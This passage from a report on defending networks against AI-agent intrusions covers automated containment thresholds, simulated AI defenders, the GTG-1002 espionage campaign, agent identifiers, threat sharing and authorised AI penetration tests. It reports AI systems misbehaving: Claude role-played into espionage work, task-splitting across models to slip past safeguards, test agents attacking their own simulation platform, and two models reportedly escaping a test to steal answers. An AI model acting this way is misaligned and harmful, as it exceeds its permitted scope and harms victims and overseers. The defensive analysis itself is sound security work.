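- actions that could interrupt an essential service, which stay with the person who has authority over it.

That person writes down in advance when they would take the service offline, for example if data theft is in progress or safety is at risk, and names a substitute. The FBI advises starting with narrow, reversible protections and setting a review time for each. A test should check that the protection takes effect and notifies someone, and that the person responsible for reversing it then does so.

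At the water company, software might revoke the billing application's key automatically. The on-call engineer could isolate the billing servers, but only the operations manager could cut the link between the office and the plant. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) relays a warning from Harry Thomas of the security company Frenos that whoever gets the alert at a small utility at 2 a.m. may also have to work out what they can disconnect without interrupting the water supply. In its guide, the FBI asks for a map of each service's dependencies, which would let that person look this up.

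### When to act automatically

A simple rule can help to sort actions into those groups. Suppose that a needless isolation costs C, a missed intrusion costs L, and the alert is true with probability p. Isolating the machine wastes (1 − p)C on average, and doing nothing loses pL. Isolation is therefore the cheaper choice when

> p > C / (C + L)

If isolating an office server needlessly costs $20,000 and a missed intrusion costs $2 million, automatic isolation is justified once the alert has a 1% chance of being true. If stopping a plant controller needlessly costs as much as missing an intrusion, the threshold is 50%. These figures are illustrative, but the server's threshold doesn't need to be exact, since doubling the cost of isolation only raises it to 2%.

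The cost of a needless isolation depends on how soon somebody reverses it. If the server's $20,000 represents eight hours offline, an analyst who reconnects it after 30 minutes reduces the cost to $1,250 and the threshold to 0.06%. Prompt review makes automatic action much easier to justify. A company with nobody on duty at night would pay the full $20,000.

The rule also assumes that nobody else would stop the intruder. If an analyst would do so in time with probability r, waiting costs only p(1 − r)L, and the threshold becomes

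> C / (C + (1 − r)L)

The server's threshold for automatic isolation stays at 1% against an agent that always finishes before the analyst can act, but rises to 9% against a slow intruder whom the analyst would stop nine times out of ten. An alert with a 5% chance of being true would therefore justify automatic isolation only against the agent.

Isolation has a cost even when the alert is true. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) makes this point about defensive actions in general. If a correct isolation costs as much as a needless one, the threshold becomes C/L. That is still 1% for the server but 100% for the plant controller, so isolating the controller automatically would never be worthwhile.

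A milder action may still be justified when stopping the controller is not. For some industrial systems, the FBI considers a restricted mode safer than a full stop. The system keeps running but accepts connections only from approved networks and known users, with nonessential functions switched off. If this does a fiftieth as much harm as stopping the controller and works equally well against the intruder, the probability of an intrusion needed to justify acting falls from 100% to 2%.

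### Attackers who trigger isolation on purpose

An attacker can try to disrupt a service by triggering its defences. Account lockouts stopped Storm-0940's password guessing, but a lockout also keeps out the account's owner. Someone could lock out every nurse in a hospital by entering wrong passwords for their accounts. Automatic isolation creates the same opportunity on a larger scale. An attacker who triggers 50 needless isolations a day, at $20,000 each, costs the company $1 million a day without breaking into anything.

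The decision rule doesn't protect against deliberate false alarms, because a team estimates p from past alerts, and a deliberate false alarm looks like a real alert. The best protection is to choose triggers that an outsider can't easily set off. Anyone can send a suspicious request to a public website, but only someone with access to the company's private code should be able to try a decoy key planted there. The response can also target the source of the attack instead of the victim. For example, blocking the address that sends wrong passwords, rather than locking the account, lets the account's owner keep working, though the attacker may have more addresses.

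A limit on automatic actions reduces the damage if a trigger still misfires. For example, the software might isolate at most five machines an hour, and never both servers in a redundant pair. An attacker could use up the limit with false alarms before starting the real intrusion, so when the software reaches it, it should page a person and switch to milder actions, such as ending sessions.

Exempting essential systems from all automatic action would give an intruder a safe place to work. These systems need a milder automatic response and someone who can quickly approve a stronger one.

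### Autonomous defenders in simulated networks

Some companies already let software isolate machines without human approval, but the software follows fixed rules, such as disconnecting any machine that shows a certain sign of malware. Researchers are trying to build defensive software that chooses its own actions. Most use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulated network, receives points for the results, and learns which actions score well.

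The best-known tests are the CAGE challenges. *Ask the Expert* (2026) describes the first two, which simulate a company network of 13 machines for 100 steps. At each step, the defender can take actions such as analysing a machine, removing the intruder's program, restoring the machine from a clean copy or setting up a decoy. The fourth challenge has a larger network and a team of defenders.

Scores on that fourth challenge reflect defensive skill less than they seem to. Rice and colleagues audited it with the two defenders that most researchers use for comparison, KEEP and H-MARL Expert. The simulator deducts points for lost work and unavailable services. It also deducts one point for every order to restore a machine, a penalty missing from the published scoring tables. The penalty applies even to orders that the simulator ignores because the defender is still busy. In the researchers' paired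 runs, H-MARL Expert beat KEEP by 51 points, 40 of which came from the restore penalty.

Only 45.6% of KEEP's restores were correct by its own criterion. By the decision rule, that rate would be good enough for office servers but not for plant controllers. KEEP also lost about six times as many points when Rice and colleagues replaced the standard attacker with one that concentrated on causing damage.

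Language models may adapt better, because they don't need training on each network. In Doppalapudi, Bastian and Shah (2026), *Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models*, one model chose which part of a simulated network to defend, then whether to isolate a machine, place a decoy or do nothing. The table compares Llama-3.3-70B with a defender that the researchers trained separately for each network. It shows the percentage of steps in which the attacker disrupted a server.

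| Machines | Trained defender | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1.22% | 0.10% |
| 100 | 5.10% | 0.05% |
| 1,010 | 15.20% | 0.00% |

Llama-3.3-70B did well only when it chose both the area and the action. When it chose the area and the trained defender chose the action, the attacker disrupted a server in 9.25% of steps on the largest network. Specialised training did not ensure good results either. A cybersecurity model of the same size did slightly better than Llama-3.3-70B on the smallest network, with disruption in 0.05% of steps, but on the largest network disruption occurred in 11.60% of steps.

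The attacker always followed the same six stages, which made the test easier. Doppalapudi and colleagues also used a single random seed, so luck may have affected the results. More importantly for a company, none of the three published measures counts healthy machines that the defender isolated, so a defender that disconnected the whole network might have scored just as well.

### From simulation to real networks

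*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) reports the most realistic comparison. The Swedish study trained automated defenders in simulation, then tested them on a network of 37 virtual machines. An automated attacker had two hours to reach its goals while simulated employees went about their work. The defenders could switch a machine off or block its traffic to other parts of the network. Five people with experience of analysing logs did the same task.

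A simple program that acted on every alert blocked the attacker but made many machines unavailable. An attacker could manipulate such a defender with false alarms. One of the trained defenders also stopped the attacker, with consistently less total harm. The human defenders kept total harm lowest because they were better than any of the programs at recognising false alarms. Their advantage might shrink against an attacker that needs minutes instead of two hours.

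Other evidence suggests that defenders lose some of their skill outside the simulator. *FOE-Dreamer* (2026) cites experiments in which success fell as low as 66% when defenders moved from simulation to emulated networks, which run real software. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 25 specialists, explains some of the causes. A defender may learn to exploit quirks that exist only in the simulator. If the simulated attacker is too predictable, the defender may fail against a real one. And if the simulation has no ordinary users, the defender may learn to stop attacks in ways that also disrupt normal traffic.

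Rice and colleagues know of no company that uses a defender trained by reinforcement learning to respond to real intrusions. For now, a company that wants automatic containment would do better with a few fixed rules, which its staff can read and test.

A language model could handle cases that those rules don't cover, provided other software limits what it can do. Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior (2026), in *PocketAgents*, let a model request only actions from an approved list and rejected any request in the wrong format. In 18 trials on a small test network, the model contained the attack 13 times, gave an answer that failed the format check four times, and chose to do nothing once. Either kind of failure leaves the intruder free to continue, so the system should then fall back on a fixed rule or page a person.

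### Preserving evidence

Containment can destroy the evidence that investigators need. Switching a machine off erases its memory, which may hold an intruder's program that was never saved to disk. Restoring the machine from a clean copy also erases its disk. Isolation is usually the better automatic action because it leaves the machine running and erases neither. An exception is a machine that ransomware is encrypting, because it loses more files each minute it runs.

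CISA tells teams to practise collecting disk images, memory captures and support bundles (diagnostic files that an appliance can export). Investigators normally copy the memory first because it changes constantly. If malware was calling a language model, the memory may contain its prompts and its key for the model service, which the provider could use to find the attacker's account.

In the cloud, most of the evidence is in logs and settings. Before removing a suspicious key from an application, the team should record who added it, when, and with what permissions. Software can do this automatically in the second before it revokes the key. The FBI recommends keeping sign-in and administrative logs for at least 90 days and saving the relevant ones before newer entries overwrite them.

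### Evicting an intruder with several footholds

An intruder who has lost one stolen key may have other ways back in. The FBI's November alert lists many that ARTEX users created:

- web shells, which are small scripts on a web server that run any command the intruder sends;
- remote-access programs;
- new SSH keys, which allow sign-in without a password;
- credentials added to existing applications;
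- new accounts with administrator rights.

ARTEX users also stole the key that a Windows domain uses to sign login tickets. Anyone with this key can forge a ticket for any account, so changing people's passwords doesn't keep the intruder out. Administrators have to replace the key twice, because the domain still accepts the previous one. Replacing it twice too quickly can interrupt logins across the company, but waiting longer between replacements gives the intruder more time.

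Finding every foothold is difficult. If an intruder has left six and the team has an independent 90% chance of finding each, it will find all six only 53% of the time. A second search by an equally good team working separately would raise the chance of finding all six to 94%. The team can also use the timeline of the intrusion to check every account, key and program that appeared after the first suspicious sign-in.

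Removing footholds one at a time warns the intruder, who can use the remaining ones to create more. Investigators have therefore sometimes watched a human intruder quietly for days, then removed every foothold at once. Waiting that long is too dangerous with an agent that can steal data within minutes. A safer approach is to isolate the affected systems immediately, search them for footholds, and remove every one before reconnecting anything.

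### Restoring service

Restoration usually takes far longer than containment. ConnectWise's Cloud Backup, for example, stayed offline for 11 days. Restoration includes closing the original way in, because an agent can otherwise attack the restored system as easily as it did the first time.

The FBI recommends keeping backups offline and unalterable so that an intruder can't delete them. The team also has to choose a backup from before the intrusion. If a company keeps 30 days of backups and the intruder arrived 40 days ago, every copy may contain a foothold. The team can still recover the data, but it should reinstall the programs from their original sources.

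Responders restore systems in order of dependency, normally starting with the account directory because staff and applications need it to sign in. Restoring the directory with a forged administrator account in it would compromise every system restored afterward. The service owner then confirms that the service works by completing an everyday task, such as paying a bill on the customer portal.

The last step is to remove the emergency measures. Some blocks can expire automatically, but others should stay until someone confirms that the risk has passed. If the team revoked a stolen machine key, it should check that each program that used the key now has its own replacement with narrow permissions. Otherwise, someone fixing a broken program may give it the same broad permissions that made the stolen key useful to the attacker.

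## Identifying legitimate agents and sharing warnings between organisations

A company that has just evicted an intruder often has information that would help the next victim, such as the address the attack came from, but the next victim rarely gets it in time. In the Storm-0940 campaign, for example, neither the law firms nor ConnectWise's customers could see that the same internet address had targeted both groups.

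Authorised agents can behave much like hostile ones, which makes it harder to interpret the fragments of an attack campaign that each organisation sees. Defenders could tell the two apart more easily if authorised agents carried proof of who runs them, and could see more of a campaign if organisations shared what they observed. Sometimes one company can already see a whole campaign because all the attacks use its AI model.

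### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed a group using its Claude model to spy on technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) names the group GTG-1002 and attributes it to the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful.

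The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security companies and were testing defences. Their framework split each attack into small technical tasks that looked harmless on their own, then gave them to several copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The human operators chose the targets and approved the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, the use of stolen credentials and the final choice of data to take.

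Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. In another, Claude spent two to six hours copying and sorting a database, and the operator spent five to 20 minutes. In these examples, the operator supplied 1% to 14% of the working time.

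The estimate covers running the attacks but may leave out preparing them. Mittelsteadt and colleagues object that Anthropic didn't explain how it measured automation or whether it counted developing the attack methods. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that building the framework was the hardest part and that people did it. He thinks the campaign would otherwise have taken a team of about ten. Claude also made things up, including credentials that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

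The role-play worked for a while, but Anthropic says the attackers' sustained activity eventually triggered detection. At its peak, the group's framework made several requests a second, more than a person could type. It also sent Claude far more data than Claude wrote back, which suggested that Claude was analysing stolen files rather than explaining things to a reader. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

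### The missing indicators

Anthropic published its account about two months after the detection and included no indicators of compromise. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that the account contained no actionable intelligence and that existing tools could already detect the techniques it described. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, explains that organisations not in contact with Anthropic had nothing to search their logs for, so they couldn't tell whether they had been victims too.

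Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but wanted to know how often people had to intervene and where the model failed. One consultant, quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, described Anthropic's account as "90% Flex 10% Value". SC Media noted that the account didn't explain the attribution to China and that no government agency had publicly confirmed it.

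Klein gave CyberScoop some grounds for the attribution, including overlaps with earlier Chinese groups and operators who kept office hours and stopped for a Chinese holiday. He also said that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with organisations that have information-sharing agreements with it. Sharing them privately makes the attackers less likely to learn what the defenders know. But a small company with no such agreement doesn't get the indicators, and it is also the least likely to have noticed the intrusion on its own.

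Anthropic has since changed its practice somewhat. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) includes indicators for several cases. It covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, so the public may have waited up to nine months for some indicators, although Anthropic had shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners where it thought that appropriate.

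### What a model provider cannot see

GTG-1002 was unusually easy for a provider to study because the attackers ran so much of the campaign on one company's model. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop she found it odd that a Chinese state group would do this when it could have used a private model. More careful groups may not appear in providers' reports.

Providers need to see how the steps of an attack fit together. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. GTG-1002 got the highest possible risk score, although dozens of medium-risk accounts had used at least as many techniques as its 30, and several low-risk accounts had used more. It stood out because it had Claude link the techniques into one operation.

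An attacker can hide those links by dividing the work between models. Suppose a provider investigates an account after 20 suspicious tasks, and an attack needs 60. If the attacker uses one provider, it will investigate a third of the way through the attack. If the attacker divides the tasks equally between four providers, each sees only 15 and none investigates. Attackers already combine models. The attacker at the Monterrey water utility, for example, used both Claude and GPT. Dividing the work can also get round safeguards. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite an experiment in which two models succeeded at malicious coding tasks 43% of the time when they shared the work, compared with 3% when each worked alone.

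Stolen API keys cause a different problem, because the requests appear to the provider to come from a paying customer. Anthropic describes a French-speaking hacktivist who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, rotating between them so that the requests blended in with the owners' traffic. The key's owner may be better placed to notice the misuse, for instance from a bill for requests that nobody at the company made.

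If an attacker uses an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, there may be no model provider to notice the attack. A cloud company might spot the unusual workload if the attacker rents its servers, but if the attacker owns the hardware, only the victims can see the attack.

### How an agent identifier works

An agent identifier is a lasting digital credential that an agent presents to the services it contacts. Mittelsteadt and colleagues illustrate the idea with an imaginary hospital whose agent submits insurance claims:

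1. The hospital registers the agent with an identity provider, which issues a signed token. The token contains the agent's identifier, the hospital's name, the model, the employee who authorised the agent and the one thing it may do, which is submit claims.
2. The agent presents the token when it contacts the insurer.
3. The insurer's server checks the signature and asks a registry whether the identifier is still active.
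4. The server compares the agent's requests with its permissions, and logs them under its identifier.
5. The agent asks for a patient's old insurance records, which it has no permission to see. The insurer blocks it and contacts the hospital, which discovers that a malicious prompt had hijacked the agent.

The third step relies on a pair of keys. The identity provider signs the token with a private key that only it holds, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone changes "submit claims" to "read all records", the check fails.

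A valid signature proves who issued the token, but a thief who copies the token can present it too. Having the agent sign each request with its own private key is safer, though an intruder who controls the agent's machine may steal that key as well. Agent identifiers therefore have the same weakness as the ConnectWise credential and need the same protections, such as narrow permissions and quick revocation.

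### What identifiers show when hostile agents don't enrol

An attacker running ARTEX on a rented server has no reason to register it, so identifiers are more useful against legitimate agents that go wrong. In the s1ngularity attack of 2025, attackers used malicious prompts to make victims' own agents help steal credentials. If such an agent carries an identifier, each service it contacts can detect that it is departing from its usual activity, and investigators can later trace which other services it contacted.

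A missing identifier can also be a clue, but a weak one until nearly all legitimate agents have one. Suppose one in every 1,000 agents that contact a service is hostile, and no hostile agent enrols:

| Legitimate agents with identifiers | Hostile share of agents without one |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 1% |
| 99% | 9% |

Mittelsteadt and colleagues think the scheme becomes useful once a plurality of agents carry identifiers. That is plausible for tracking known agents, since each one can be tracked as soon as it enrols. But at 50% adoption, a missing identifier only doubles a very small suspicion. That might justify a lower request limit or more detailed logging, but hardly a block.

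Even those figures assume that the service knows which visitors are agents. An agent using an ordinary web browser can look like a person, and people don't carry agent identifiers either. A missing identifier is therefore most useful as a clue on an API that only software uses. The operator of such an API could also refuse any agent that doesn't identify itself. Attackers would then try to steal an identifier or obtain one by fraud, and repeated attempts to register would themselves be suspicious.

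### Standards and adoption

The cryptography is mature, but by May 2026 dozens of incompatible schemes were emerging and none was clearly ahead. Mittelsteadt and colleagues discuss several:

- **OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A)** extends a protocol that many websites already use for sign-ins. The hospital example follows it.
- **MCP-I** adds identity to the Model Context Protocol (MCP).
- **Web Bot Auth**, from the internet company Cloudflare, lets an operator sign its agents' web requests. It identifies the operator but doesn't distinguish one of its agents from another.
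- **Microsoft Entra** gives agents identities within a company's own systems. Administrators can see unusual sign-ins and mark an agent as compromised.

Checking an agent's identity is easiest inside one company, where the same system issues and checks identities. Between companies, current schemes are much better at showing who operates an agent than what it is allowed to do. Proving which model and code an agent is running is harder still, because it keeps calling new tools and starting other agents.

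Developers and services each have little reason to adopt agent identifiers until the other does. Mittelsteadt and colleagues want governments to solve this by requiring or subsidising identifiers in critical infrastructure, starting with finance and health care. Both sectors expect many outside agents and already have strict regulators. American health systems must already give each user a unique identifier, so that rule would need only a small extension to cover agents. A waterworks that doesn't deal with outside agents would gain much less from identifiers and could simply block those agents.

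### A common standard for alerts

Mittelsteadt and colleagues also propose a standard for public warnings about hostile agents. The GTG-1002 account, which they use as one of their examples, would have fallen well short of it:

| The proposed standard asks for | What Anthropic published in November 2025 |
|---|---|
| A prompt public warning | An account about two months after detection |
| The exact model version | The product name, Claude Code |
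| The degree of automation, using agreed definitions | 80% to 90%, with no method of measurement |
| The attack framework and how it got past safeguards | An outline of both |
| Indicators and behaviour to search for | A description of behaviour, but no indicators |

The standard would give high priority to attackers' methods and tools, and low priority to addresses and file hashes, which attackers can easily change. Anthropic's later findings support that choice. A Russian espionage group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware, then rebuild the malware until the products no longer detected it.

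Organisations need a shared vocabulary to describe attack methods, and the usual one is MITRE ATT&CK. Guru and colleagues matched all 13,873 actions in their data to ATT&CK entries, but found no entry for an AI that links the stages of an attack and decides for itself when to change course. Anthropic is discussing additions with MITRE.

More detail can also help attackers, who can read public alerts and adapt. A precise account of how someone tricked a model could teach others the trick. A sensible compromise would be to send that account to model providers first and publish it after they have fixed the weakness, much as researchers do with software flaws. The signs victims need to look for in their logs could be shared immediately. Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose that an industry group quickly write the first version, leaving a formal standard to bodies such as the US National Institute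 of Standards and Technology. They admit that companies might ignore it.

### The proposed Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange

Public alerts describe attacks that somebody has already recognised. Recognising an attack that runs across several providers requires combining evidence from them. Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose an Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange (ACE), in which AI developers and cloud companies would pool signs of hostile agents, warn potential victims and coordinate action against the attackers. In the example of 60 tasks divided between four providers, the ACE could see all 60, but it would have to work out that they belonged together, which is difficult when the attacker uses a different account with each provider.

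Several existing bodies do part of this work. An information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), such as WaterISAC, passes warnings between companies in one sector.

| Body | Who takes part | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Sector ISACs | Companies in one sector | An attack across many sectors |
| CRISP, run by the electricity ISAC | Electric utilities | Activity on AI and cloud platforms |
| Frontier Model Forum | Developers of the most advanced AI | Cloud companies and smaller AI developers |
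| National cyber agencies | Mainly one country's organisations | Attacks that cross borders |
| ACE (proposed) | AI developers and cloud companies worldwide | Models on attackers' own hardware |

CRISP is the most useful precedent for sharing data quickly. Each participating utility installs a device that automatically sends network data to a central team in near real time. The programme covers about 70% of the North American electricity market. The ACE could place similar sensors where customers' requests reach its members' models, or collect data from a shared network of honeypots.

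The ACE's institutional model is the Global Signal Exchange, which Google launched in 2024 to fight online fraud. The exchange has grown from 40 million signals to more than 700 million, and about 60% of those it shares are new to the organisations that receive them. This shows that rival technology companies will share data on a common threat. Fraud may be an easier subject, though, because a fake bank website has no honest use, whereas a request to test a server for flaws may come from a criminal or from a tester hired by the server's owner.

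### How long the ARTEX warnings took

Under the existing system, government warnings about ARTEX took weeks to appear in autumn 2026. The FBI dates malicious use of the tool to August at the latest, but it issued its first alert on 13 November, at least ten weeks later, and its list of suspicious addresses about three weeks after that. CISA issued its alert on 30 November, 40 days after Microsoft had publicly tied the tool to Storm-0940.

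Some of that delay was probably unavoidable, because investigators may have discovered the August attacks only when they looked back. The agencies may also have warned some victims privately. Even so, Harry Thomas of Frenos told Zurier that the government was late. If the FBI sees the same attack at three companies, he wants the fourth to hear "while there's still time to act", with advice on what to look for, what to do first and whom to call.

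A written alert can't warn the next target in time when an intruder needs less than three hours. Even if officials had cut the ten-week delay to one week, Storm-0940's next victim would still have had to rely on its own defences during the attack. Alerts help organisations close weaknesses beforehand and search their logs afterwards. Warning the next target during an attack requires software that sends reports directly to other software, as CRISP does.

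### Privacy, liability and cost

Data detailed enough to identify an attacker can also reveal private information about legitimate users. A model provider's records may include customers' conversations about their health or business. Identifiers reveal which companies work together and what they use agents for. Keeping such records for future investigations may conflict with European privacy law, which requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need. Members of an exchange could replace names with consistent codes, so that analysts can see that the same agent appears in several reports without learning who filed them. Such methods exist, but Mittelsteadt and colleagues say few organisations use them yet, and they add complexity. The exchange would also be an attractive target, since its files would show attackers what defenders can detect.

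Companies also worry about legal trouble. Sharing data with competitors can raise questions under competition law, and in May the future of the main US law on sharing cyber threat information was uncertain. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security told Zurier that some organisations may dislike receiving alerts because they may later have to answer for how they responded. Legal protection for members that share in good faith would help with the legal risks of sharing warnings, but not with the risk of receiving them.

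The cost would burden some organisations more than others. Large AI and cloud companies could supply the computing power, as Google does for the fraud exchange, but a hospital would have to buy software that reads identifiers and stores the extra logs. Membership fees would give the ACE a steady income, though charging for warnings would exclude many of the organisations that most need them. Government funding would avoid this but make the exchange depend on one country's budget and politics.

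### False reports

Sharing also spreads mistakes. If 2,000 companies automatically block every address an exchange reports, one report that wrongly lists a payroll service's address could leave them unable to pay their staff. An attacker who joined the exchange, or took over a member's account, could cause the same damage deliberately. Mistakes about people may be harder to correct. GTG-1002 posed as security testers, so real testers can resemble it, and a shared list of banned customers could shut an honest testing company out of every major model at once.

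The usual safeguard is to wait for reports from several independent members, which takes time. In October, that delay might have been acceptable. Before the ConnectWise sweep began, the four law firms could have met a rule requiring three reports, but only if they had noticed the password guessing.

Members could also respond to a single report with something milder than a block, such as having their software move any alert involving the reported address to the front of the queue. If the report was wrong, an analyst would lose a few minutes. On 15 October the report would have been right, and every company that received it and was watching the right log would have immediately looked into a backup application signing in from that address.

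## Testing whether the defences work

A company can find out whether it is watching the wrong log before a real intrusion by authorising an AI agent to attack its network. This exercise tests every step of the defence, from recording the attack in a log to revoking an access key. Benchmarks of AI triage skip the first step because they start from records that somebody has already collected.

### Planning an authorised exercise

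Suppose the water company wants to know whether it would catch someone using its billing application's key. The exercise might go like this:

1. **Agree the scope.** Managers sign a list of the systems the agent may attack, the methods it may use and the hours. Suppliers whose systems it might reach have to agree too.
2. **Set stop conditions.** A named person watches the agent and ends the test if it leaves the list, slows a service or reaches real customer records.
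3. **Attack.** The agent gets a test key to a copy of the billing system, with the same logging and detection rules as the original.
4. **Record.** For each step, the testers note the time and whether each control did nothing, logged it, raised an alert or blocked it.
5. **Repair and reset.** The team fixes the gaps and clears away the accounts, keys and alerts that the test left behind.
6. **Repeat.** The agent tries the same attack again, then a different one.

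An AI agent may not stay within a test's written limits. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, found that when their attacking agents were blocked from their targets, they went after the platform running the simulation and the defender's own machine. Dawson and Wood (2026), in *StealthBench*, describe a worse case from July 2026, in which two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to steal the test's answers. A firewall therefore needs to enforce the test's scope, and the person watching needs a switch that cuts the agent's connection.

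Testing on a live network is possible with enough supervision. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents on a university network of about 8,000 machines. One researcher watched the agents at all times and could stop them, while someone from the IT department watched the network's logs. No agent left the agreed scope. Some versions of the researchers' own agent cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional tester, though the $18 presumably excludes the cost of supervision.

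Testing on a copy of the system is safer. In AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, AI agents attacked a staging version of the institute's own research platform, which had the same defences as the real one but no real data. The agents started with an ordinary researcher's access, and one model chained five steps to reach other users' data for less than £150. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agents' activity, while a more advanced one flagged some of the aggressive behaviour, such as repeated attempts to take on other credentials. AISI then fixed the flaws. But a copy has few ordinary users, so the team still has to count false alerts on the company's real logs.

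Managers also have to decide whether to warn the security team. A team that expects an attack will probably respond faster than usual. If the team isn't warned, whoever runs the exercise should keep a live record of the agent's actions. When analysts find activity that isn't in that record, they should treat it as a real intrusion.

### Why a plant needs a replica

Lin and colleagues warn that a large network scan can degrade services much as a denial-of-service attack does. A scan might only slow an office network for a while, but it can crash an old controller in a plant. Ordinary computers can also fail under test. In one run by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, Windows workstations crashed and the attacker could not finish.

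The water company could instead set up a spare controller of the same model, load a copy of the real program and connect it to a simulated pump. The agent can then rewrite the program while engineers check whether the monitoring sensor detects the change and whether the safety limits hold. On the live network, the agent can try to get from the office into the buffer zone, with a firewall rule blocking it from going further.

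A replica contains only what the engineers know about. If a contractor left a modem in the plant, nobody will have copied it, so the company still needs the outside scans and calls to suppliers.

### What to measure

In a hypothetical first run, the agent signs in with the billing key at 10:00 and reads a password from the vault at 10:05. At 10:14 it starts guessing passwords on other machines, which sets off the first alert. It copies out a test file at 10:31, and an analyst cuts off its access at 10:52. The team then turns on logging for the vault and adds a rule that revokes the key automatically.

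| Measure | First run | After repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Attack steps logged | 5 of 6 | 3 of 3 |
| Attack steps that raised an alert | 1 of 6 | 1 of 3 |
| Time to first alert | 14 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Time to containment | 52 minutes | 6 minutes |
| False alerts per day | 2 | 5 |
| Service lost to the response | None | Billing offline for 40 minutes |

The team detected the first attack but did not contain it until 21 minutes after the file had left the network. Having alerts for only a small share of the attack's steps matters less than this delay, because one early alert is enough if somebody acts on it. Unlogged steps make it harder for investigators to work out later what the intruder took.

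The last two rows show that the faster response took billing offline, because the software revoked the key when nobody had a replacement ready. In the first run, the analyst had issued a new key beforehand. The next fix is therefore to keep a spare key.

A useless defence can look perfect if the test doesn't check whether the network still works for its users. In Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' study, an attacker on a simulated network of 30 machines captured 20 of 30 targets when nobody defended them. It captured none when AI defenders covered every machine, but those defenders had blocked so much traffic that every server became unreachable.

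As before, both times are measured from the attacker's first action. One of the study's defenders contained an attack only 16 minutes after detecting it, but that was 48 minutes after the attack began.

### AI attackers against AI defenders

Few published experiments have tested AI attackers against working detection. *Autonomous Adversary* (2026), a study of AI agents as attackers in security tests, leaves their detectability for future work. Two of the most detailed experiments come from Alias Robotics, a company that develops security AI. Both use Claude Opus 4.6 as the attacker and the same two simulated networks.

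One network imitates a company and has default passwords on several important systems. The other imitates two organisations in a military exercise and has much stricter internal barriers. The defender was also an AI, with a working SIEM, endpoint tools and a 30-minute head start. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran the attack with and without it, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the company's own smaller model, alias2-mini:

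| Network | Defender | Machines taken | Time to detection | Time to containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | None | 11 | – | – |
| Company | Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | About 2 hours | Never |
| Company | alias2-mini | 11 | About 20 minutes | Never |
| Military | None | 16 | – | – |
| Military | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 32 minutes | 48 minutes |
| Military | alias2-mini | 0 | Never | Never |

On the company network, the Claude defender changed every domain password but left the monitoring system's default passwords unchanged. The attacker signed in there and found a new administrator password in the logs, which had recorded the defender's commands. The defence still increased the time the attacker needed from about four hours to twelve. Companies should check whether their logs record commands that contain passwords.

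In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) ran 20 more attacks, with the attacker imitating five state-backed groups. All ten attacks on the company network succeeded, but on the military network the defence held or the attack ended in stalemate every time. The defenders detected the attacker in 13 runs, after a median of 30 minutes, and missed it in four. The other three runs gave no usable detection time.

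Fast detection did not predict a good result. The fastest detection, at eight minutes, came in a run where the attacker took all 12 machines. The researchers attribute the good results to the layout of the military network and, on the company network, to changing default passwords before the attack. That is consistent with the case for hardening, but the experiment used only two networks, which differed in several ways, so it can't show how much each difference contributed.

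The attackers were noisy, and most alerts came from their scanning and password guessing. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues had told their attackers to be stealthy, but one still made more than 6,000 password guesses. The researchers think their results probably overstate how well defenders would detect a real attacker. The agents could be much quieter once inside the network. In eight of the ten company-network runs by Balassone and colleagues, the attacker took over the defenders' endpoint-management tool and used it to send commands that looked like normal administration.

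Dawson and Wood measured noise across more models. They gave eight models 14 hacking tasks, for 560 runs in total. Each model completed the task without giving itself away in at most 54% of its runs. Some of the other runs failed at the task, and a panel of language models judged stealth instead of a real detector, so the result doesn't show that defenders would catch the rest. The agents also had no instructions to be stealthy.

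### A commercial product under test

Most companies use commercial security software, which is harder to evaluate. In *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Prinos and Brush (2026) attacked an eight-machine laboratory network 20 times while Microsoft Defender XDR protected it. They used NodeZero, an autonomous penetration tester sold by their employer, Horizon3.ai.

In the runs compared, Defender detected between 86% and 100% of recorded events but prevented at most 15%. The high detection figure is weak evidence of the share of attack steps caught. NodeZero took about 120 actions per test, while the first run in each comparison contained between 1,475 and 3,479 events, so most of those events were presumably Defender's own records. To measure the share caught, a company should divide the number of attack steps detected by the total on the attacker's list.

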